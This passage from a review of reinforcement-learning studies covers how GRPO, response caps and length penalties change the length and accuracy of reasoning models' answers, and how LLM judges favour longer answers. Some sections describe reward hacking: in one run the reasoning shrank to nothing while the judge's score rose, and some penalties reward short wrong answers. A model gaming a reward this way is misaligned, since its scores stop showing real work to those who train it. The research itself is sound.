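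After reinforcement learning, the scores were 68.8% and 74.2%. The sampling settings also differed, but a change of prompt may account for most of the 46-point gain that Wang and colleagues report. It could also account for much of the shortening, because a base model that handles the template badly may produce needlessly long responses. Kim and colleagues started from a prompt that already worked and found no clear change in length. Their comparison is also confounded, because they tested the trained version of this model with the chat template.

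The choice of loss made little difference to how much these models' responses shortened. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wang and colleagues found that average response length over four tests fell by 28.0% with GRPO, 28.3% with Dr. GRPO and 25.1% with GSPO. In contrast, the image-and-text model described in the previous section gave much shorter responses under GSPO and longer ones under GRPO. The losses may have had similar effects here because the base models wrote so much unnecessary text that training with any of them removed it.

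Models write some unnecessary text after their answers, and Wu found that this text kept shrinking even after scores had levelled off. Wu could count these tokens because the prompt asked for answers in a box, but the count leaves out responses with no box. Scores levelled off early with all three methods Wu tried for computing advantages, including GRPO.

Wu's loss averaged over tokens rather than over responses, so GRPO's division by response length can't explain why responses got shorter. A simpler explanation is that correct answers that ended properly reinforced the end-of-sequence token, making the model more likely to stop once it had answered.

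Fatemi and colleagues, *CodeReasoner*, and Wang and colleagues report total response lengths, so part of the shortening may also have been in text after the answer. These lengths are therefore weak evidence that the reasoning became more concise, even where accuracy rose.

### Higher accuracy at the same length

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B themselves, using GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. Accuracy peaked at step 150, and mean length stayed stable throughout. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they used a version that Liu, Chen and colleagues had already trained with Dr. GRPO.

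They then tested whether the trained models' responses were better in some way not reflected in their length. When they fine-tuned the original 3-billion-parameter model on its own right answers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.9% to 58.7%. When they fine-tuned it on right answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 64.5%, slightly above that version's 63.6%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points from its own right answers and 11.6 points from right answers by its trained version.

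Both sets of training examples contained only right answers, and the models that wrote them produced responses of similar length. The second set must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the quality or clarity of the steps. The experiment shows that responses can become much better training material without changing in length, but it doesn't identify what made them better.

The trained models also used words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" less often. Researchers often take these words as signs that a model is checking its work, but a fall in their use doesn't prove that the models checked less. When Zeng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, the frequency of a similar list of words barely changed, while another method detected a clear rise in checking. They also reviewed responses manually and found some that recalculated a result without using any of the listed words.

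Of the ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not produce longer responses after training. The mean length of responses that ended normally barely changed, and most of the change in overall length came from the share of responses that were cut off at the length limit. PPO and GRPO led to similar lengths and accuracy. Zeng and colleagues suggest that responses did not get longer because the model can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time. They also suggest that it may have had little need for longer responses because it already did well on the kind of problem used in training.

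### Runs in which responses grew

Zeng and colleagues trained the other nine models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* with GRPO, a higher cap of 8,192 tokens, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They averaged the loss over all tokens in a group, as DAPO does, so dividing by each response's length could not have caused the growth in response length. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose for every model, for instance from 12.1% to 20.9% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

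To learn what filled the longer responses, they asked GPT-4o to look for four behaviours in answers to olympiad problems:

- backtracking, or dropping an approach after finding an error
- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps
- enumeration, or working through several cases

In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, the shares of responses with verification and enumeration rose to roughly three to four times their low starting levels. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B set subgoals about four to five times as often as before, with smaller increases in verification and enumeration. Qwen2.5-7B showed these behaviours from the start, and their frequency hardly changed, although its average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 55.2%.

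For the first two models, this is better evidence of a change in reasoning than the length curve alone. But a longer response has more room for a check or a second case, so the share of responses with at least one can rise even if the rate per thousand tokens doesn't. GPT-4o also had instructions to look actively for beneficial behaviours, which may have inflated its counts both before and after training.

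Gemma-2-2B-it had the largest relative change in response length. Under GRPO, its average response over four tests grew to eight times its original length, and its average accuracy rose from 6.9% to 11.1%. Wang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning had taught the model to answer briefly, and that GRPO reinforced longer reasoning because it led to the right answer more often. But the final average length was close to the stated limit of 3,072 tokens, which would also happen if most responses ran until the limit cut them off.

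Gemma may not have needed all this text. The researchers' own method adds a score for each segment of a response, based on how much that segment raises the probability the model assigns to the known answer. With this method, Gemma's responses averaged 2,399 tokens, compared with 3,115 under ordinary GRPO, and accuracy was slightly higher at 11.7%.

### The counting experiment and its controls

Chaudhry's experiment is the best controlled of these. Each problem gives a range of integers, a series of filters and transformations, and a final operation such as a sum or a median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on three sets of problems: easy ones, a mixture of difficulties, and the problems in that mixture that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. Chaudhry repeated the training on each set three times, with different random seeds.

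GRPO raised accuracy at temperature zero from 67.3% to 74.3% after training on the easy problems, 78.8% on the mixture and 77.8% on the selected problems. Most of the gain came from hard problems, on which the base model scored 29.0% and the model trained on the mixture scored 58.0%. Training made the model more reliable but did not enable it to solve problems that the base model could not. Given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

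The comparison method was rejection sampling, which draws many responses from the base model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. For each set of problems, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for rejection sampling and only one for GRPO. Rejection sampling still improved accuracy little or not at all, reaching 65.9% to 69.6%, which is 8.4 to 10.9 points below GRPO on the same problems. It did reduce the share of responses that ran to the cap, from 4.3% to between 2.0% and 3.1%. GRPO improved accuracy more but produced longer responses than rejection sampling.

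Repeating rejection sampling three times, each time from the latest model, raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1% on the selected problems. GRPO's remaining lead could be due to learning from wrong answers, fresher samples or other training differences, so the comparison doesn't show that length caused it.

Two more runs used the same GRPO recipe and mixed problems but changed the reward. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with a random reward and was 63.7% with the format reward from the first section, which any finished answer earned. Each control was a single run, but the gaps from 78.8% are probably too large to come from variation between seeds. The gain in accuracy therefore depended on rewarding correct answers.

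The extra length also seems to have depended on the correctness reward. Dividing the training tokens by the 19,200 rollouts gives an average of about 1,200 tokens per rollout with the correctness reward, 560 with the format reward and 480 with the random reward. The problems, the loss and the cap were the same in all three runs, so none of these alone made the responses long.

The cap on response length kept the full effect of training from being measured. On a harder set of problems, with wider ranges and more steps than any in training, the cap cut off 13.0% of the base model's responses and 47.5% of those from the model trained on the mixture. Accuracy across all responses rose only from 25.0% to 30.8%. Among responses that finished, it rose from about 29% to 59%, but that comparison favours the trained model if its finished responses were mostly to easier problems.

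### Failures in both directions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, the responses of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes sound as well as text, shrank almost to nothing. The reward covered the correct answer and the required tags around the reasoning and the answer, so a nearly empty reasoning block could receive the same reward as a full one. The paper also notes that a model can pick the right option without attending to the audio.

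When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on hard mathematics problems, it rarely earned a reward, and its responses became much longer but no more accurate. With easier problems, its average accuracy rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, but many responses still reached the length limit, and the researchers found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

Zeng and colleagues tried a penalty of −1 for any response that did not put its answer in the required format. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training it lost accuracy and its responses became much shorter. A sudden change in length in either direction can thus be a warning sign, and researchers can't tell from length alone whether a model is improving.

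### Which factor best predicts the direction

Starting response length best separates the models that became shorter from those that became longer. Among the table rows that give figures, every model that began above 1,200 tokens became shorter, and both models that began below 400 became longer. Starting length also explains why the two Qwen Math models moved in the opposite direction from Gemma under the same training settings. It depends partly on the prompt, which can make the same base model verbose or fairly direct.

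Starting length predicts whether responses get shorter or longer partly because it limits how far they can move. A model that answers in 345 tokens can't shorten its responses by thousands of tokens, and a model whose responses already reach the cap can't lengthen them much. Starting length may therefore show mainly which direction has room for change. It is also of little use for predicting what happens to models that start in between.

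Problem difficulty predicts changes in response length less well across models than within one model. The distilled models' responses became shorter in training on hard competition problems, while DeepSeek-Math-7B's became longer on some of the easiest. But when Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three levels of difficulty, easier problems led to shorter responses and lower accuracy, and on the easiest set responses became shorter than at the start. Similarly, in Chaudhry's runs, the cap cut off 3.0% of responses after training on easy problems and 8.7% on the same test after training on the mixture. Both results fit the earlier argument that frequent success favours stopping, though harder problems may also teach a model to write out more steps.

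The cap on response length does not by itself explain whether responses became shorter or longer. They became shorter in *CodeReasoner* with a cap of 4,096 tokens and longer in Chaudhry's experiment with a cap of 4,352. The share of responses that reach the cap is more informative. It was about 35% at the start of the *CodeReasoner* run and 4.3% for Chaudhry's base model on the test problems. A cap that affects a third of responses pushes strongly toward shorter ones, but that share also depends on how long the responses are at the start.

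We can't separate the effects of the three factors in these logs because the factors changed together. Distilled models start with both long responses and a good chance of solving hard problems. Zeng and colleagues deliberately gave weaker models easier problems, which makes sense for training but means that difficulty varied with the model. The runs also differ in prompts, losses, reward details and when researchers stopped them. Many have only one seed, and researchers may be more likely to publish a length curve that shows a striking change.

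Even perfectly predicting whether responses will get longer or shorter would not establish whether length affects accuracy. Writing more may help a model find the right answer, or the model may write more because it has learned a method that takes more steps. In Chaudhry's controls, rewarding correctness produced both higher accuracy and longer responses. But the controls changed the reward, not the length, so they can't show whether the extra tokens were necessary.

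## Controlled experiments with response caps and length penalties

When several settings change together, researchers can't tell from a training log which one shortened responses. Wang, Yu and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effects of two settings, the reward for short responses and the cap on response length. They had noticed that methods which reward short responses usually also cap them at about 4,000 tokens during training, although developers train the starting models with caps of 16,000 to 24,000. The lower cap alone might therefore explain some of the shortening.

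Their run with a 4,000-token cap used plain GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. It started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a distilled model already trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 52.4% to 53.6%, while the average response length fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775.

About 29% of the starting model's correct responses fail the checker when cut off at 4,000 tokens. When this happens in training and shorter responses to the same problem succeed, GRPO gives the truncated response a negative advantage, which makes all its tokens less likely, including those in any correct steps.

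Wang and colleagues compared this run with three methods that control length explicitly, all starting from DeepScaleR with a 4,000-token cap. LAPO learns a suitable length from the model's successful solutions, and ThinkPrune lowers the token limit in stages. Responses averaged 4,127 tokens with LAPO and 4,004 with ThinkPrune, slightly more than with plain GRPO. L1-Max, which trains a model to stay within a stated maximum, cut the average to 1,828 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 48.0%.

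The accuracy gain from plain GRPO depends heavily on AIME 2024, one of the five tests, which the researchers also used to help choose checkpoints. Accuracy rose by 5 points on that test, but the average over the other four rose only from 57.0% to 57.3%. On those four, LAPO averaged 58.0% and ThinkPrune 57.7%, so their length controls may have protected accuracy a little even if they didn't shorten responses any further.

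Later in training, the accuracy of the plain GRPO run fluctuated and then declined. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, dropped quickly, which reduces variety among the rollouts. The selected checkpoint also did worse outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5% as its responses shrank from 4,860 tokens to 1,515. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its lead over chance.

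As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose step-level advantage selection (SAS), which keeps the cap but changes which parts of a response the update affects. SAS splits each response into steps at blank lines and ranks the steps by the average log-probability of their tokens. In correct responses, the 30% of steps with the lowest probability get an advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce uncertain digressions. In failed responses, the 30% with the highest probability get zero, so training doesn't penalize steps that may have been sound in a response that the cap cut off.

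With SAS, accuracy on the mathematics tests was 54.5% at 3,407 tokens, and GPQA accuracy rose to 37.2%. When the researchers chose the steps at random, responses were almost the same length (3,455 tokens), but mathematics accuracy was lower, at 53.4%. The choice of steps seems to matter more for accuracy than for length.

### The cap used in testing

Wang and colleagues tested every model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which handicaps the starting model because it writes the longest responses. On AIME 2024 its responses averaged 6,755 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit.

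Luo, Tan and colleagues, who made DeepScaleR and trained it with a context of up to 24,000 tokens, reported higher scores for it on all four tests that can be compared:

| Test | DeepScaleR, its makers' figure | DeepScaleR, 8,000-token limit | After GRPO with a 4,000-token cap | After SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.1% | 33.8% | 38.8% | 39.8% |
| MATH | 87.8% | 86.4% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
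| AMC | 73.6% | 67.6% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 50.0% | 47.2% | 47.1% | 48.2% |

The two figures for DeepScaleR differ most on AIME, where its responses are longest, as expected if the limit causes the difference. The model's accuracy after further training with the cap was lower than its developers' figures on all four tests.

Other differences between the two sets of tests may contribute. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepScaleR with a limit of 32,000 tokens and got 38.8% on AIME 2024, the same as the capped model's score. Its responses averaged 9,978 tokens, which is above Wang and colleagues' 8,000-token limit. But its MATH-500 score was 82.4%, lower than the one Wang and colleagues measured with the shorter limit, so the temperature or the answer checker must matter too. The gain of 1.2 points could easily disappear if both models had 32,000 tokens. The shortening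 would probably look larger, because the 8,000-token limit also holds down the starting model's average length.

### Five rewards for the same four responses

Researchers who want shorter responses usually change the reward. A hypothetical group of four responses, each capped at 8,000 tokens, shows how the main designs differ. Two are correct, with 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two are wrong, with 1,000 and 7,000. In the formulas, r is the reward, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the response length in tokens.

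- A flat penalty subtracts the same amount per token from every response: r = c − 0.3ℓ/8,000. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this design.
- Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only right answers: r = c(1 − α·σ((ℓ − m)/s)). Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to that problem. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, every right answer earns more than any wrong one. The example uses α = 0.2.
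- The adaptive length penalty (ALP), from *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), grows with the share p of the N responses that are right: r = c − βℓ·max(p, 1/N). Easy problems therefore carry a stronger penalty than hard ones. The example uses β = 0.3/8,000.
- Truncation gives r = c up to a limit, here 4,000 tokens, and r = 0 beyond it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, build their method on this rule.
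- Multiplicative rescaling divides the reward by a factor that grows with length: r = c/(1 + αℓ/L), where L is the mean length of the whole group. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call their version GR3 and use α = 0.33 for mathematics.

The table gives each response's reward, followed in brackets by its GRPO advantage.

| Reward design | Right, 2,000 | Right, 6,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 7,000 |
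|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Flat penalty | 0.93 (1.13) | 0.78 (0.83) | −0.04 (−0.76) | −0.26 (−1.20) |
| Right answers only | 0.95 (1.10) | 0.85 (0.89) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| ALP | 0.96 (1.07) | 0.89 (0.92) | −0.02 (−0.88) | −0.13 (−1.11) |
| Truncation | 1 (1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| GR3 | 0.86 (1.23) | 0.67 (0.74) | 0 (−0.98) | 0 (−0.98) |

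Truncation gives a correct 6,000-token answer the same reward as a wrong one. The 4,000-token cap in the DeepScaleR experiment applied this rule. Wang and colleagues describe that run as having no length reward, while Liu and colleagues call the same rule the simplest length penalty.

The flat penalty raises the short wrong answer's advantage from −1.00 to −0.76, so the update discourages that answer less than it should. If the weight were above 1.6 instead of 0.3, this answer would get a higher reward than the long right one. Even at 0.3, the penalty can reinforce a wrong answer when the group has no right ones. If all four responses were wrong, every advantage would be zero without a penalty. With the flat penalty, the 1,000-token answer would get an advantage of 1.18, slightly more than the short right answer gets in the table, so the update would reinforce it as strongly as a right answer.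 A smaller weight wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and the weight cancels out.

ALP has the same weakness under GRPO. Its formula, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also uses in its sweep of penalty strengths, subtracts the length penalty from the reward for wrong answers too. The penalty therefore still applies when every answer in a group is wrong, and its lower weight on hard problems then cancels out, as any other weight would. Discarding these groups would avoid the problem. *Just Enough Thinking* reports that models trained with ALP cut repeated checks and redundant exploration on familiar problems and remained thorough on difficult ones.

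Penalizing only right answers fixes the problem in groups where every answer is wrong, but it causes a problem when every answer is right. With a linear penalty, four right answers with the same lengths as the four wrong ones above would get the same advantages, so the update would make the 6,000- and 7,000-token answers less likely even though they are right. Li and colleagues show that a smaller penalty doesn't prevent this in GR3 either, so they discard groups in which every response earns the maximum reward.

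When rewards are only 0 or 1, GR3 also penalizes only right answers, but it measures length differently from Arora and Zanette's design. If a problem has two right answers of 200 and 210 tokens, each is one standard deviation from their mean, as are the answers of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens in the example. Arora and Zanette's formula therefore gives the two pairs identical rewards, even though the lengths differ by 10 tokens in one pair and 4,000 in the other. GR3 divides by the mean length, so it gives the answers of 200 and 210 tokens nearly equal rewards.

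Length penalties could make models too terse on easy problems. Li and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.9% before training to 76.0% with α = 0.01 and 60.5% with α = 0.2. On the much harder AIME 2024, both versions scored about 41%, up from 30.0%. In one response, the model compressed the rotation of a complex number into a single line and got it wrong.

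Arora and Zanette had much better results with a 7-billion-parameter model after only 100 steps. Responses became about 50% shorter on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% shorter on MATH with accuracy 1 point lower, and 16% shorter on AIME 2024 with accuracy slightly higher. Unlike GRPO, their method doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. The damage may therefore depend on longer training or on combining this penalty with GRPO.

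### Which models gained accuracy

The next table gives averages over each paper's mathematics tests. The tests differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Method | Starting model | Test limit | Length | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4,000-token cap | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 8,000 | 5,118 → 3,775 | 52.4% → 53.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| L1-Max | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 8,000 | 5,118 → 1,828 | 52.4% → 48.0% | Wang and colleagues |
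| ThinkPrune | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 8,000 | 5,118 → 4,004 | 52.4% → 53.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| LAPO | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 8,000 | 5,118 → 4,127 | 52.4% → 53.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| SAS | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 8,000 | 5,118 → 3,407 | 52.4% → 54.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| DLER | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 32,000 | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| DLER | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 32,000 | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% | Liu and colleagues |
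| DLER | Llama-Nemotron, 8B | 32,000 | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4% → 73.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| GRPO, 16,000-token cap | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 32,000 | 11,770 → 10,774 | 52.1% → 59.6% | Li and colleagues |
| GR3 | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 32,000 | 11,770 → 5,721 | 52.1% → 62.2% | Li and colleagues |
| GRPO, 16,000-token cap | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 32,000 | 9,406 → 8,970 | 68.4% → 71.1% | Li and colleagues |
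| GR3 | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 32,000 | 9,406 → 5,340 | 68.4% → 73.5% | Li and colleagues |

DLER and GR3 are stronger cases than the DeepScaleR runs, because a 32,000-token limit leaves the starting models much more room to finish.

Liu and colleagues argue that truncation lowers accuracy mainly because standard GRPO handles it badly. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a 4,000-token limit, its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. Early in training, all 16 responses scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they all ran over the limit. Later, all 16 responses were correct on nearly 40% of problems. These easy problems pulled response length down to about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Clipping also blocked updates to about 1% of tokens, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively" that often open a new line of reasoning.

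DLER keeps the truncation rule and changes the rest of the training. It discards groups whose rewards are all zero or all one, allows larger increases in a token's probability before clipping, and divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. With these changes, length fell quickly and then rose again towards the limit. When Liu and colleagues replaced truncation with other penalties in the same recipe, including those of L1-Max and a method called Laser, the models reached different points on roughly the same trade-off between length and accuracy. For these models, the choice of penalty seems to have mattered less than the rest of the training method.

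Much of the reduction in steps came from wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers fell from an average of 245 steps to 108, and its wrong answers fell from 736 to 131.

The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose on three tests but fell on MATH, from 95.4% to 95.0%, and on AIME 2024, from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the declines to their public training problems, which may be too easy for such a strong model. They then took the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaled them down and added them to the original model. AIME accuracy rose to 66.7%, and the average response across all tests was 3,237 tokens, still 46% shorter than the original model's.

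DLER's gain at 7 billion parameters is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues found almost no change on AIME 2024, from 55.4% to 55.6%. Li and colleagues tested the released model and found that accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5% on AIME 2024 and from 39.4% to 35.6% on AIME 2025, but rose on two easier tests.

The choice of baseline matters even more, because papers on shorter reasoning often compare a trained model with its starting point, and reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy even without a length penalty. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter DLER model averaged 57.9%, up from 52.1% for the starting model. Plain GRPO with a 16,000-token cap, trained on the same problems, reached 59.6%. DLER matched or beat it on MATH-500 and AMC with about a quarter of the tokens, but scored 5.3 points lower on AIME 2024 and 3.6 points lower on AIME 2025. DLER's shorter responses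 may have limited how much training improved its accuracy on hard problems.

GR3 did better than plain GRPO on average at both sizes. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. Their group filtering may also contribute, since it changes which problems the model trains on. In the same comparison on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the smaller model scored 24.9% with GR3 and 23.4% with GRPO, while the larger model scored 41.6% with GR3 and 42.4% with GRPO. GR3 used roughly 30% fewer tokens in both cases, so its effect on length was more consistent than its effect on accuracy.

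### Penalties that destroyed reasoning

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with different rewards, keeping all other settings the same. With the flat penalty, responses on MATH-500 shortened from 5,553 tokens to 3,279 in the first 400 steps, while accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, responses averaged 561 tokens and accuracy was 68.0%. On AIME 2025, the model went from nine correct answers out of 30 to none over the full run.

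The paper attributes the collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers, especially in groups where every answer is wrong. Its claim that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in such a group converge can't be right, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9. It would be enough to claim that when rewards differ only because of length, a trivial difference in length produces an update as large as one produced by the difference between right and wrong answers.

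Three further runs combined a bonus for short right answers with a very small penalty on wrong ones, and all three collapsed. The printed formula for these runs would reward longer wrong answers, which contradicts the paper's explanation, so the flat penalty is the clearer test. Of two runs that penalized only right answers, one also collapsed, ending at 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens, while the other ended at 84.4% and 2,255 tokens. With so few runs, it is hard to say how much safer it is not to penalize wrong answers.

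Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, rewards short responses only when the answer is correct, and reduces that reward when accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% accuracy overall on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, but accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

Li and colleagues also found that additive length penalties reduced task performance at every weight they tried, because the policy could gain reward more easily by writing less. They dropped the method from Kimi k1.5, which penalizes wrong answers that are long relative to others in their group, from their comparison because training with it collapsed.

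A larger model provides the most extreme case. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a model for English and Indian languages that has about 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. In an experimental version that they did not release, the reward came mainly from a judge that saw the answers but not the reasoning before them. The length of the reasoning drifted, so they tried three ways to control it:

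- A bonus for the shortest reasoning cut its mean length from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved.
- A target length, with a lower reward on either side of it, shortened reasoning by 60% and cost more than 25 points on AIME.
- A penalty that applied only above a generous budget preserved the judge's scores without pulling the model towards a particular length. They adopted this one.

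The judge's score rose even though the model's reasoning had disappeared. Many open-ended requests need little reasoning, so a model can score well on them and still lose the ability to solve competition problems. This model is larger than the others here and was trained with a different reward, but the bonus resembles the flat penalty in that the model could get it without solving anything.

### How much of the shortening comes from the reward

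Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer a model towards something other than its main goal, in this case brevity. Comparing runs with and without such a term shows roughly how much it shortens responses.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO with a 16,000-token cap shortened the average response by 8% at 1.5 billion parameters and 5% at 7 billion. GR3 shortened it by 51% and 43%. GR3's length term therefore accounts for roughly five sixths of the reduction in the smaller model and nine tenths in the larger one. On MATH-500, the length term accounts for all of the smaller model's reduction, because plain GRPO lengthened its responses from 5,399 tokens to 7,138, while GR3 shortened them to 2,214.

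The share is smaller in Lee and colleagues' runs. A reward for accuracy alone shortened responses on MATH-500 by 26%, compared with 62% for ACOER, so about two fifths of the reduction needed no length term. Some of that 26% may come from the training cap of 8,192 tokens, or from fewer endless loops, which are more likely at the temperature of zero used in these tests. Zhang and colleagues also found that small models became more concise when trained with a 4,096-token cap and no length penalty, and that adding a penalty shortened their responses further without reducing accuracy.

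The response cap could account for all the shortening under LAPO and ThinkPrune, since plain GRPO with the same cap shortened responses more than either method did. The cap counts as reward shaping if giving zero reward to answers past the limit is a length reward. In practice it works like one, and the developers choose the limit.

In most of these experiments, the cap or penalty the developers chose explains more of the shortening than training for accuracy does. The eight-problem runs by Fatemi and colleagues are an exception, since responses became much shorter with no length penalty. The training problems, loss function and starting model can also affect response length.

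Chen and colleagues shortened responses without changing the reward. Their method, QLPO, samples 16 responses per problem and keeps eight for the update. It preserves the proportion of correct answers but favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones. They trained DeepScaleR with QLPO and with plain GRPO and tested both with a 32,000-token limit. Accuracy differed by less than 1 point on each of five tests, but QLPO's responses were 16% to 61% shorter. On OlympiadBench, plain GRPO nearly doubled the starting model's average response length, from 9,265 tokens to 17,138, while QLPO reduced it to 6,621. The runs weren't identical, though, because QLPO sampled twice as many responses in training.

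## Tests of whether judges prefer longer answers

A judge or reward model can favour answers of a certain length without anyone intending it. The usual test changes an answer's length without changing its content and checks whether the grade changes. *BabelJudge* (2026), a set of tests for judges in several languages, appends repeated sentences to a response. The padded version contains nothing new, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding length.

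In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its ordinary responses with versions that contained the same text three times. The repeated versions won less than half the time. When the researchers asked for more detail instead, the detailed responses beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 seems to have preferred longer responses for their additional content rather than their length.

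Hu and colleagues divide response quality into desirability, which covers correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with length. They estimate information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Entropy doesn't distinguish useful information from irrelevant or false claims, so a judge that favors high-entropy responses may be rewarding either a fuller answer or claims it hasn't checked. Prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical responses raised its win rate against its ordinary responses from 50% to 70%. The judge was also GPT-4, so human readers might not find the responses that much better.

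Whether added text is padding or information also depends on the reader. If a solution says that twelve pens make four packs of three, adding "because 12 ÷ 3 = 4" is padding for an adult but may help a child.

Tests with known right answers partly avoid this problem. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs short right answers with long wrong ones, and long right answers with short wrong ones. In the hardest pairs, the right response is little more than the final answer, and the wrong one is a long, persuasive chain of reasoning. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short right ones.

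Researchers can also measure length bias without rewriting the answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second would score +0.20. But the two groups contain different questions, so the score also reflects any difference in difficulty.

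### Five judges on padded and truncated answers

Soumik tested five judges in an audit called *Judging the Judges*, which is separate from the training study of the same name mentioned in the first section. For 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short response and an expanded version that was supposed to add no new facts. The short responses averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Ties count toward neither share.

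A second test used 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and copies cut to about 40% of their length. In this test, the longer answer was more complete.

| Judge | Preference for longer, simple prompt | Reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning and a rubric | Chose complete over truncated, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
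| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The truncation test can't reveal a preference for length, because a judge that only counted words would also choose every complete answer. But it rules out one explanation for the low scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which is that they ignored length because they failed to notice missing content.

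With 50 pairs and few ties, the scores have a standard error of about 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 and GPT-4o's −0.04 are both compatible with no preference. The preference for longer answers is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro but less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so a preference for the longer response in them was a preference for the original rather than for padding.

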